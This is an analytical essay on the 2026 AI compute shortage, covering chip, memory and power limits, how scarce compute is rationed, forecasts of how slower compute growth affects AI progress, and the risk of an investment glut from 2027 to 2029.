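Nvidia says its hyperscale customers got their Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). This is a seller's claim about its best customers, but if it is roughly right, those companies had powered halls waiting, the opposite of what Nadella described a year earlier. Nvidia also reported that its data centre revenue rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion for the quarter, and customers who couldn't plug in their processors would be unlikely to keep doubling their orders.

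Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also suggest that the shortage was in chips, particularly memory. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory agreements. The company evidently worries more about running out of memory than about its customers running out of power.

Margins are harder to interpret. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs, but that could be due to better chips as much as to a shortage. The rise in TSMC's margin during 2026 is better evidence of a shortage, because TSMC was already the dominant foundry before the shortage began.

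The continued use of old processors is another sign. An A100 takes up power that a Blackwell would turn into far more computing. An owner who was short of power but could buy all the Blackwells it wanted would presumably scrap its A100s. Instead, A100s were renting for more than in January. (Some older halls can't cool the newest systems, which may explain part of this.)

Developers still pay heavily for quick power, as the rush for gas turbines shows, which they wouldn't do if they expected chips to remain the only shortage. Late data centres also still hold up smaller companies. Arcee, a startup that makes open AI models, lost a deal for computing capacity when its partner's data centre was late, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

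Chips were probably the tighter limit for the largest buyers during most of 2026, but that could reverse in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If the supply of powered buildings grows more slowly than that, processors will start to pile up in storage again.

### How companies share out scarce compute

TSMC charges less for wafers than its customers would pay, so it has to choose who gets them. Chiam and colleagues, who call TSMC a "kingmaker", say it put AI companies ahead of phone makers in 2026 because AI chips are larger and sell for more, and because AI companies' long commitments make their demand easier to predict. Personal trust may matter too. Baker says that Nvidia has never had a contract with TSMC and that the two companies settle things by handshake.

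The choice can involve a large part of TSMC's output. SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, according to ITHome. If it used only Rubin systems, it would need about 550,000 3nm wafers, which is between a fifth and a quarter of what TSMC would make in a year at its late-2026 rate.

Companies that rent out compute ration it through contract terms. Hindustan Times reports that established suppliers now demand multi-year contracts and larger down payments. Startups that can't meet those terms sign with less reliable suppliers or hire brokers to find compute for them. One broker's chief technology officer found AI servers running in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

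Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to SpaceX, whose Grok competes directly with Claude. Sen reports that the payments should reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. But from early 2027 either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may pay less than the full amount.

An AI company then has to divide its compute between training new systems and serving users. Serving users earns money now, while training may produce a better system that earns more later. Musk has leaned towards immediate revenue. He reportedly told his engineers to put revenue per processor ahead of scores on AI tests, and SpaceX rents out processors it could have used to train Grok.

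Research teams also compete with one another for compute, even at Google, which designs its own AI chips. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher. Hindustan Times reports that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, though the report doesn't establish that the cut was the reason.

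Users feel the shortage through limits and prices. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another question, but the answer uses compute that the company could have sold to someone else. Companies therefore cap what subscribers can use, or charge by the amount used. Baker said in May that AI companies severely limited even subscribers who paid $250 to $300 a month, and that anyone who wanted the best answers needed a usage-based plan. He also cited an unnamed analysis that found Claude was producing 70% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for the same question. He took this as rationing, but it could also mean that Anthropic had made Claude more concise.

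Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly despite the shortage. Chiam and colleagues say it added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more compute. Baker and his host guessed in May that, without limits on compute, its annualised revenue would have been $100–200 billion instead of about $50 billion. Their guess leaves out the effect on prices, which would probably be much lower if Anthropic and its competitors all had unlimited compute.

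### Who gains from scarcity

Whoever owns the scarcest input gains the most. In 2026, those owners were memory makers, TSMC and anyone who already had processors running, including neoclouds with old A100s. Large AI companies could at least sign long contracts, while startups and individual subscribers had the least bargaining power.

We can use the invented company from earlier to test Baker's argument that a power shortage favours the most efficient chips at almost any price. Suppose each old processor costs $30,000 and earns $80,000 over its life, after electricity. With 300 megawatts, the company can run 100,000 of them and make a profit of $5 billion. The same power could instead run about 67,000 new processors, which do the work of 133,000 old ones. They would earn about $10.7 billion before the cost of buying them, so the company would make more money with the new processors at any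 price below $85,000 each.

With plenty of power, the company could use two old processors in place of one new one, so it wouldn't pay much more than $60,000 for the new one. The power shortage therefore adds about $25,000 to what the maker of the new chip can charge. Even if the old processors were free, the company would do better with the new ones as long as the new ones cost less than $40,000 each. Baker is right that efficiency can matter more than the price of a chip when power is short, but "almost any price" is an exaggeration, because the limit depends on what the extra computing earns and drops when rents fall.

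## How a slower supply of compute affects AI progress

Scarce compute may slow AI progress as well as change who gets processors. The slowdown should be smaller than the drop in chip growth suggests, because AI companies also keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. How much smaller depends on whether those discoveries also need chips, which researchers disagree about.

### Four routes from compute to capability

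The most familiar way that more compute advances AI is by allowing larger training runs. A bigger model trained on more data generally performs better, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020.

Experiments use even more compute than final training runs. Before a developer commits to a final training run, its researchers test new designs and methods, mostly on a smaller scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments.

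A model can also use more compute per answer by writing out intermediate steps first. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this has brought particularly large gains on harder problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. But the extra computation runs on the same processors that serve paying customers.

The last route is revenue. A better model earns more money, which pays for more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues apply this loop to a single company, they assume that it can buy more chips without raising their price much. That assumption failed for the industry as a whole in 2026, when part of the extra money went to more expensive memory and higher rents. A shortage therefore weakens this route even when revenue is growing quickly.

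### A worked slowdown

Researchers combine chips and methods in one quantity, *effective compute*:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. If a new method matches last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

Suppose that physical compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x, until a shortage cuts the growth of physical compute to 2.5x. Suppose also that every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability.

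We can measure AI progress in units of time using the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose time horizons were doubling every four months before the shortage.

| | Before the shortage | Efficiency still grows 3x | Efficiency slows with compute |
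|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of physical compute a year | 5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Growth of efficiency a year | 3x | 3x | 1.9x |
| Growth of effective compute a year | 15x | 7.5x | 4.7x |
| Doublings of effective compute a year | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Speed of progress | 100% | 74% | 57% |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4 months | 5.4 months | 7 months |

In the middle column, the shortage removes one of nearly four doublings a year, so progress continues at about 74% of its former speed. In the last column, the number of efficiency doublings per year falls in the same proportion as the number of compute doublings, and progress slows to about 57% of its former speed.

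These differences grow over time. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 64-fold without the shortage, about 22-fold in the milder case and about 11-fold in the harsher one. A capability that would arrive in two years without the shortage would take about 32 months in the milder case and 42 in the harsher one.

### Do better methods need more chips?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, support the harsher case. Their model has two steps:

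growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

growth of efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so halving growth of 5x a year gives about 2.2x a year. The paper puts s at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, everything on the right side of the equation is proportional to that rate, so halving it halves the growth of the time horizon. In a version of the model where human researchers contribute to efficiency and hiring continues as before, progress slows by about 45% instead of 50%.

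Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but used very different amounts of training compute. Across 30 data points, a single straight line (on logarithmic scales) explained about 91% of the variation within each group, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The test does not cover the second step, which separates the harsher case from the milder one. For that step, they assume that experimental compute drives efficiency, and they acknowledge that others could dispute this. Their estimate of efficiency growth, 3.5x a year, has a confidence interval of about 2x to 37x.

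In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some methods save more compute when a developer uses more of it, which is another reason why efficiency might depend on compute. The team trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which underlies today's systems. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

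The researchers then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved by a total of about 3,360x since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The other innovations tested made little difference individually. If the same pattern holds in future, a developer whose compute stops growing will also miss most of the gains in efficiency.

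The extrapolation is long, because their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while frontier models have many billions. It also conflicts with an earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted statistical models to published results and found that this kind of scale-dependent improvement was negligible. Controlled experiments can separate the effects of compute and methods better than the historical record, in which both improved together. But the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues stops at 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that recent progress comes increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and nobody has shown that those techniques depend on scale in the same way.

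Past experience may exaggerate how much AI progress depends on growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute kept growing. If researchers expected a long shortage, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed number of chips. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

The evidence doesn't settle which column of the table is right. Between 57% and 74% seems a fair guess for a lasting slowdown of that size. The effect could be milder at first, since a company can protect its final training runs for a while by cutting experiments.

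### When compute growth might slow

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, gives a reason to expect a slowdown even if companies have enough money. A company can rent a small number of processors almost immediately and buy tens of thousands within about half a year, but larger expansions have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Epoch roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the wait.

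Investors want to see what one round of spending produces before they pay for a much larger one, so longer lead times slow growth. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2x a year, a rate at which it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected it to reach that value around 2035. Lead times increase with the size of a project rather than the speed of growth, so they aren't quite a governor, though they would flatten the growth curve in a similar way.

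A year later, the slowdown hasn't appeared in the companies' spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic also shortened its wait for processors by leasing ones that SpaceX had already installed, which other companies can't all do at once.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would delay AI progress, using OpenAI's internal projections as reported by The Information. In those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They estimate that this slowdown would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that can complete them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress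 towards them happens during the slowdown. The dates already look late because the forecast started from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, and that length has grown faster since.

Growth in training compute could also slow if training runs stop getting longer, even without a shortage of chips or power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of that growth since 2020 to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Without that contribution, growth would fall from nearly 5x a year to about 3x, unless developers added processors faster.

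Longer-range estimates of chip supply allow more growth. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 Epoch study, found that chip production could support a training run of about 9 × 10^29 operations by the end of the decade. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. At 5x a year, the 1,800-fold increase between them would take a little under five years, so the central estimate would let the trend continue until about 2030. But the study's range was very wide, and its low end would stop the trend in late 2028. The study also came out before the memory shortage of 2026.

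Earlier predictions of a slowdown give some reason for caution about new ones. In an older report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected researchers to move away from relying on ever more compute, and doubted that better hardware and algorithms could fully compensate. Developers now use far more compute than they did then.

### Could AI research continue on a fixed number of chips?

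All these forecasts might be wrong if AI systems took over AI research. If a model could do the work of a human researcher, its developer could run thousands of copies. They would find more efficient methods, which would let the same chips run more or better copies. Progress might then accelerate without new chips, and a wafer shortage would do little to slow it. This possibility is known as a software intelligence explosion.

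Adding researchers may not speed up AI progress much if the supply of compute stays fixed, because researchers need to run experiments. If ten times as many share the same processors, most of them may wait longer for their turn. Good researchers can save compute by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the need for compute one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, but still concludes that there is a good chance compute wouldn't be a bottleneck.

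*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so companies should have shifted heavily towards it if the two are easy to substitute. Economists call this ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, compute and researchers can largely replace each other, and an intelligence explosion is at least possible with a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, whichever input is scarcer limits progress.

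The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest frontier model, so the compute needed for a useful experiment grows every year. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how large a useful experiment has to be.

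The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. The analysis assumes that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of the compute going to experiments, makes it nine times training compute. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but a ratio that changed over the years could invalidate the second result in particular.

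Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of substitution and ask how strong the whole loop is:

strength of loop = efficiency gained per unit of research effort × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

If the feedback loop's value is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in chips or staff, while at values below 1 each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The loop's first term is taken as about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is taken as 6.5, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI score. With these values, the loop reaches 1 if each extra ECI point makes research about 15% more productive.

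Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since the first version of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. From this, the paper estimates the actual productivity gain at about 9% per index point, compounded. It describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, but also expects the gain per point to be rising.

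At 9%, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. Each improvement leads to another about 56% as large, and together they add up to about 2.3 times the original. Improvements from new chips are multiplied in the same way, so a company that gets fewer chips also loses the further gains those chips would have led to. As long as the loop's strength is below 1, AI research speeds up progress, but progress still depends on the supply of compute.

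Other evidence on how much coding agents help AI research is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, which suggests they find the agents increasingly valuable. But when METR tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model, the agents ran out of useful ideas after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding improvements. Agents also need chips to run, so during a shortage they compete for chips with the experiments they are meant to design.

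Parker Whitfill co-wrote three of these papers, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Newer theory hasn't filled the gap either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

### The record to late 2026

If a shortage of compute had already slowed AI, capability should have grown more slowly after compute did. So far the opposite has happened.

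| Measure | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing about 6x a year in 2023 | Growing about 2.5x a year since 2024 |
| Total AI computing capacity | Growing about 3.3x a year | Up 2.6x in a year, on Epoch's November 2026 estimate |
| Best ECI score | Up about 8 points a year before April 2024 | Up about 15 points a year since |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling about every 7 months, 2019–2025 | Doubling about every 3–4 months since 2024 |

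The quarterly figures come from Epoch AI and measure new chips, not the installed total. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 3.3x figure. It may not be strictly comparable with the later 2.6x figure, which counts only one type of calculation, but the two are consistent with a gradual slowdown. The ECI rates come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the index has continued to rise at the faster rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026.

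METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate is a little over four months. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by May 2026. Its measure would therefore be a poor guide to any slowdown that began after that.

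The ECI's single score hides differences between fields. For example, Epoch found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. It is also unclear whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

These measures show no slowdown caused by chips or power, but they can't rule one out, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved with more chips. Estimating this is harder than usual because several other things changed at the same time. Developers learned to train models to reason at length, AI systems began to help with research, and newer chips became better suited to running agents. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Leading AI companies may also have protected themselves from scarcity by taking a larger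 share of the world's compute, which can't continue indefinitely.

Rapid AI progress also made compute scarce by increasing demand for AI. Rapid progress and scarcity would therefore appear together even if scarcity was slowing progress.

The effect of a slower compute supply on AI progress would take several years of data to detect, even if nothing else had changed. Suppose total compute had kept growing at 3.3x a year instead of slowing to 2.6x, and that supply caused the whole difference. By a rough calculation using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5, the best ECI score would have risen about 1.5 points a year faster, or about 3 if efficiency had also improved faster. In September 2026, the top three models that Epoch listed scored 166, 164 and 162, so one year's loss would be no larger than the gaps between competing models.

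### Chinese developers under export controls

American export controls come closer to an experiment, because they restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips but not American developers' access. The difference in hardware is large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

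If Chinese developers had 7% of their American rivals' compute and equally good methods, the Americans would have about 14 times as much effective compute. In the illustration, effective compute grows 15x a year, so the Chinese developers should trail by about a year. The actual gap may be smaller. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among open-weight models (those anyone can download) on its index of cyber skills. The best closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier.

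That comparison is loose. Horinger is one site, and nothing links it to GLM-5.3. The index covers only cyber skills, and China's best closed models could be ahead of its open ones. Following is also easier than leading, because followers can copy published methods and train on the output of American models. If everyone were short of chips, there would be no leader to copy. The Chinese record is therefore evidence that a developer with less compute can stay close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence that the frontier itself could advance as fast if everyone had less compute.

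The export controls have also had gaps. Epoch's analysis of trade data is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, and until recently Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in South-East Asia.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would take time to have a visible effect. A developer that always has a fourteenth of its rival's compute stays about a year behind but improves just as fast. The gap widens only if its compute grows more slowly than its rival's. If Chinese compute doubled each year while American compute tripled, and efficiency tripled in both countries, Chinese developers would fall about two months further behind each year. Now that they can't rent chips in South-East Asia, the gap may start to widen in 2027. If it grew by much more than two months a year, that would be the best evidence yet that chip supply limits the pace of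 AI.

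## Whether delay smooths the investment cycle or makes it worse

Scarce chips could steady spending on AI even if they have little effect on how fast it improves. Baker thinks they do steady spending, because companies that can't buy enough chips can't build too much. But chips, memory and power all take years to supply, and industries with long lead times tend to order too much during a shortage and then receive it all at once. Whether that happens with AI depends largely on whether the people ordering new capacity allow for what is already on order.

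### The case for smoothing

When processors are scarce, each one has a user and starts earning back its cost as soon as it is running. Baker contrasts this with 2000, when he says 99% of optical fibre lay unused, according to The Transcript Desk. A cap on what companies can buy also lets them pay for a larger share of their purchases out of profits, so disappointing returns would hurt shareholders more than lenders.

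Clode (2026), who manages technology funds at Janus Henderson, makes a fuller version of this case in *Guardians of the AI galaxy*. He argues that for three years after ChatGPT's release, AI companies mostly used capacity left over from weak demand for phones and PCs, so by January 2026 chipmakers had barely begun to build for AI. Meeting the most ambitious AI forecasts would require three to five times as much advanced logic and memory capacity. Since a factory takes about three years to build, investors could already see roughly how much supply there would be until 2028.

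Clode also expects today's chipmakers to show more restraint than those of 2000. There were 18 DRAM makers then and there are three large ones now, so fewer companies might oversupply the market. Chipmakers' move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers also contributed to the glut after 2000, because the larger wafers have 2.25 times the area and new factories therefore produced far more chips. Clode doesn't expect that to happen again.

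He claimed only that the brake would last for the next couple of years, and intended to watch whether chipmakers' plans for 2026 pointed to oversupply later. TSMC has since raised its budget twice.

Baker's evidence is that chipmaking has had no true capacity cycle since the late 1990s. He credits TSMC, which pools the demand of many customers. If nine customers' demands each vary independently by 30% around their average, their combined demand varies by only 10% (30% divided by the square root of nine), so one shared factory needs much less spare capacity than nine separate ones. But if their demands tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, the total varies by about 27%. Pooling worked well when phones, PCs and servers shared TSMC's lines, but it will work less well in 2027, when Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of the company's 3nm output.

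The record is also less smooth than Baker suggests. Clode describes severe oversupply in the early 2000s, which he blames partly on new factories. In 2023, TSMC's annual sales fell for the first time since 2009. Baker hedged his claim with "maybe arguably", and he distinguishes gluts of factories from gluts of stored chips.

### How waiting can cause a glut

Suppose that customers want 200 units of capacity and the industry has 100. New capacity takes three years to arrive, and each year builders order half of the shortage they can see:

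new orders = ½ × (demand − capacity)

After a year nothing has arrived, so the shortage looks the same and they order another 50. More careful builders subtract what is already under construction, known as the pipeline:

new orders = ½ × (demand − capacity − capacity on order)

| Year | Orders if builders ignore the pipeline | Resulting capacity | Orders if builders count the pipeline | Resulting capacity |
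|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 25 | 150 | 6.3 | 150 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 3.1 | 175 |
| 5 | 0 | 250 | 1.6 | 187.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 275 | 0.8 | 193.8 |

Builders who ignore capacity that has been ordered but not yet delivered stop ordering in year 4, when installed capacity matches demand, but another 75 units are still on the way. If they count those pending orders, capacity approaches 200 units and never exceeds it.

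A longer wait makes the careless builders' mistake worse. If capacity took only one year to arrive, they would never pass 200, because each order would arrive before they placed the next. With a two-year wait their capacity peaks at 225, and with a four-year wait at 325. So delay alone doesn't smooth the investment cycle. The careful builders avoid a glut, however long the wait, because they count what they have already ordered.

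A limit on how much anyone can build in a year works differently from a delay. If toolmakers can equip only 25 units a year, the careless builders' capacity peaks at 237.5 in year 8 instead of 275 in year 6, so the glut is half the size and comes later. A shortage of EUV machines and a board's cap on spending are both limits of this kind. Baker's argument fits them better than it fits the years it takes to build a factory.

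Builders who count the pipeline can still overbuild if their forecast is wrong. If demand drops to 150 in year 3, they end up with 187.5 units, a fifth of them idle. Builders who ignore the pipeline end up with 250, two-fifths of them idle.

### Duplicate orders and buffer stocks

A shortage also makes demand look larger than it is. A customer that needs 100 chips but expects to receive only half its order may order 200, or order 100 from each of two suppliers, then cancel the extra once supply improves. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) examines how retailers who each behave sensibly can turn a small shortage into a large bubble this way. It cites Cisco, the network equipment maker, which lost over $2.5 billion on unsold stock after retailers inflated their orders.

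According to MHL News, the business professor Erica Plambeck found that Cisco had not accounted for duplicate orders in its backlog, so it kept expecting high demand after the technology economy had begun to slow. She said Intel and other chip companies had similar problems. Her paper with Mor Armony shows that such errors can lead a company to build too much or too little.

Customers also keep more in stock when deliveries take longer. In Versolexis, Baker says the iron law of semiconductors is that "customer buffer inventories have to equal lead times". A customer that uses 10 chips a month and waits three months for delivery therefore keeps about 30 in stock. If the wait grows to six months, it wants 60. To build up the extra 30 over three months, it doubles its orders to 20 a month, even though it uses no more chips. If other customers do the same, the queue gets longer and everyone wants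 more stock. When the wait returns to three months, the customer has 30 chips too many and orders nothing for three months.

Supply-chain researchers call this growth in swings the bullwhip effect. *Cash-Flow Bullwhip Effect in the Semiconductor Industry* measured it in 238 semiconductor companies from 2010 to 2020 and found an average of 2.77. If that is a ratio of variances, as is usual, orders swing about 1.7 times as widely as sales. Three such companies in a supply chain would turn a 10% swing in sales into a 46% swing in orders, which helps explain why ASML's suppliers are wary of expanding. The effect was smaller in larger companies, which somewhat supports Clode's hope that a few big chipmakers will behave better than many small ones.

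AI processors are expensive to hoard because they lose value quickly and could be rented out instead. Customers are more likely to over-order memory and other cheap parts, or to sign contracts for too much compute. The AI startups that were renting out spare servers in autumn 2026 had, in effect, built a buffer stock of compute.

### Evidence from ships and memory chips

Bulk shipping is a useful comparison because ships, like factories, take years to build, and shipowners order them without knowing what they will earn. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied returns on ships that carry dry cargo such as grain and ore. When ships earned a lot, used ships became more expensive and owners ordered more new ones, but later returns tended to be low. The paper explains this with a model in which owners expect strong demand to last longer than it does and don't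 fully account for how many ships their competitors are ordering. These owners resemble the careless builders in the simulation.

Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, studied the same industry and found support for Baker. Her model uses second-hand ship prices to estimate what owners expect a ship to be worth. She then compared delays that lengthen when investment is high, as they do in practice, with a constant delay and with no delay. Removing the delays lowered prices but made investment higher and significantly more volatile.

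A wait that lengthens as orders rise fits the definition of a governor, so this supports Baker's thesis better than anything in the history of chips. The benefit also has a cost, because customers pay more while they wait.

The two papers are compatible. Delay can discourage owners from rushing to order in a boom when they anticipate how the market will respond, as they do in Kalouptsidi's model. It can also hide competitors' orders from owners who don't look for them. For AI, the effect of delay depends on how well chipmakers and developers keep track of what others are building.

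The memory industry has not kept track of demand well. In February 2022, MIT's Yossi Sheffi warned that over-ordering of chips was widespread (Supply Chain Digest, *Global Microchip Crisis Sewing Seeds of Recession, MIT's Yossi Sheffi Says*, 2022). The same month, Seifert and Isaksson (2022) described supply-chain managers double-ordering and producers expanding to meet phantom demand. Micron lost about $6 billion in 2023, and the long pause in building left memory makers short of capacity when AI demand arrived.

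That glut came after the industry had shrunk to three large makers, so consolidation doesn't prevent gluts. Caution may not restrain investment for long either. Memory makers were cautious because they had just lost money, and they are building again now that prices are high. TSMC also made its cuts around the time of its bad year and has since expanded.

### Who keeps track of what is on order

TSMC is well placed to know what is in the pipeline for advanced processors, because most of it is TSMC's own and the company checks its customers' forecasts against their building sites. It could still misjudge demand for AI, or expand too much for fear of losing customers to Intel and Samsung.

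Each of the three memory makers knows its own plans but has to guess the other two's. They started building only once prices were high, which looks more like a reaction to the current shortage than a forecast of the next one. Long contracts may help, because a customer that has promised to buy for several years can't cancel a duplicate order so easily.

Electricity supply has the most builders, and they have the least reliable information about demand because so many of the projects in the queues will never be built. Turbine makers have to decide how much of this demand is real. Baker said in December 2025 that Caterpillar planned to raise its capacity by 75% over the next few years. By May he was warning makers of power and cooling equipment that much of their new capacity would arrive just as data centres in orbit became practical. Even if orbital data centres never become practical, turbine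 makers could still have expanded to supply power plants that are never built.

So the risk of a glut is probably highest in memory and power equipment and lowest in advanced processors, where Baker thinks the restraint matters most.

### What is due between 2027 and 2029

The capacity that companies ordered during the shortage will arrive at different times.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
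| Chips | TSMC opens a 3nm factory in Tainan and its second Arizona factory; its 2nm capacity more than doubles | TSMC opens another 3nm factory in Tainan and one in Japan | Factories that opened in 2027 and 2028 approach full output |
| Memory | Little new capacity until late in the year | Factories begun during the shortage start production | Output from those factories keeps rising |
| Power | SpaceX plans about 10 gigawatts of new computing capacity | Off-grid solar ordered in late 2026 could be running by the end of the year | Some data centres that finished PJM's faster study may connect |

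If demand keeps up, 2028 should bring relief rather than the glut that Jay Goldberg expects.

Chipmakers could have a glut even if people use more AI every year. Suppose the industry runs 100 gigawatts of compute and demand grows 40%, so companies buy another 40 gigawatts of equipment. If growth then slows to 20%, they need only 28 more (20% of 140). Demand is still growing, but equipment purchases fall by 30%. Chipmakers that had expanded to supply 50 or 60 gigawatts a year would have far more capacity than they could sell. Replacing worn-out processors would soften the fall.

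The shortages could also end at different times. If memory is the last to recover, unused processors and powered buildings may accumulate until it does, and then they would all come into use at once. If power stays short in places such as PJM's region, chip factories could be half idle while customers in those places still can't get enough compute.

Phone and PC makers would provide a cushion for TSMC, because some of them would buy more 3nm wafers if prices fell.

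For memory makers, falling AI demand could make the glut worse. HBM takes up so much wafer area per bit that switching half of its 2026 wafers back to ordinary DRAM would increase ordinary DRAM supply by roughly 15% to 20%, on top of whatever the new factories produce.

Demand is already in some doubt. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that in October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) noted "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than expected, or may bring smaller economic gains. The fall in processor rents that autumn also suggests weaker demand. But Nvidia's data centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, and TSMC was still raising its sales forecasts.

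### How companies are paying for it

Baker said in May 2026 that companies were still funding the buildout overwhelmingly from operating cash flow, but that has become less true as they borrow more. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 42% of the $725 billion in capital expenditure that the four largest planned for 2026. The comparison is rough, because the Bank may count other companies as hyperscalers and not all the bond money will go on that year's capital expenditure.

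The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt. According to Realtid's *IMF*, the IMF reports that hyperscalers now account for 10% of bonds issued worldwide by companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 1% in 2024, and that their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, is shrinking fast.

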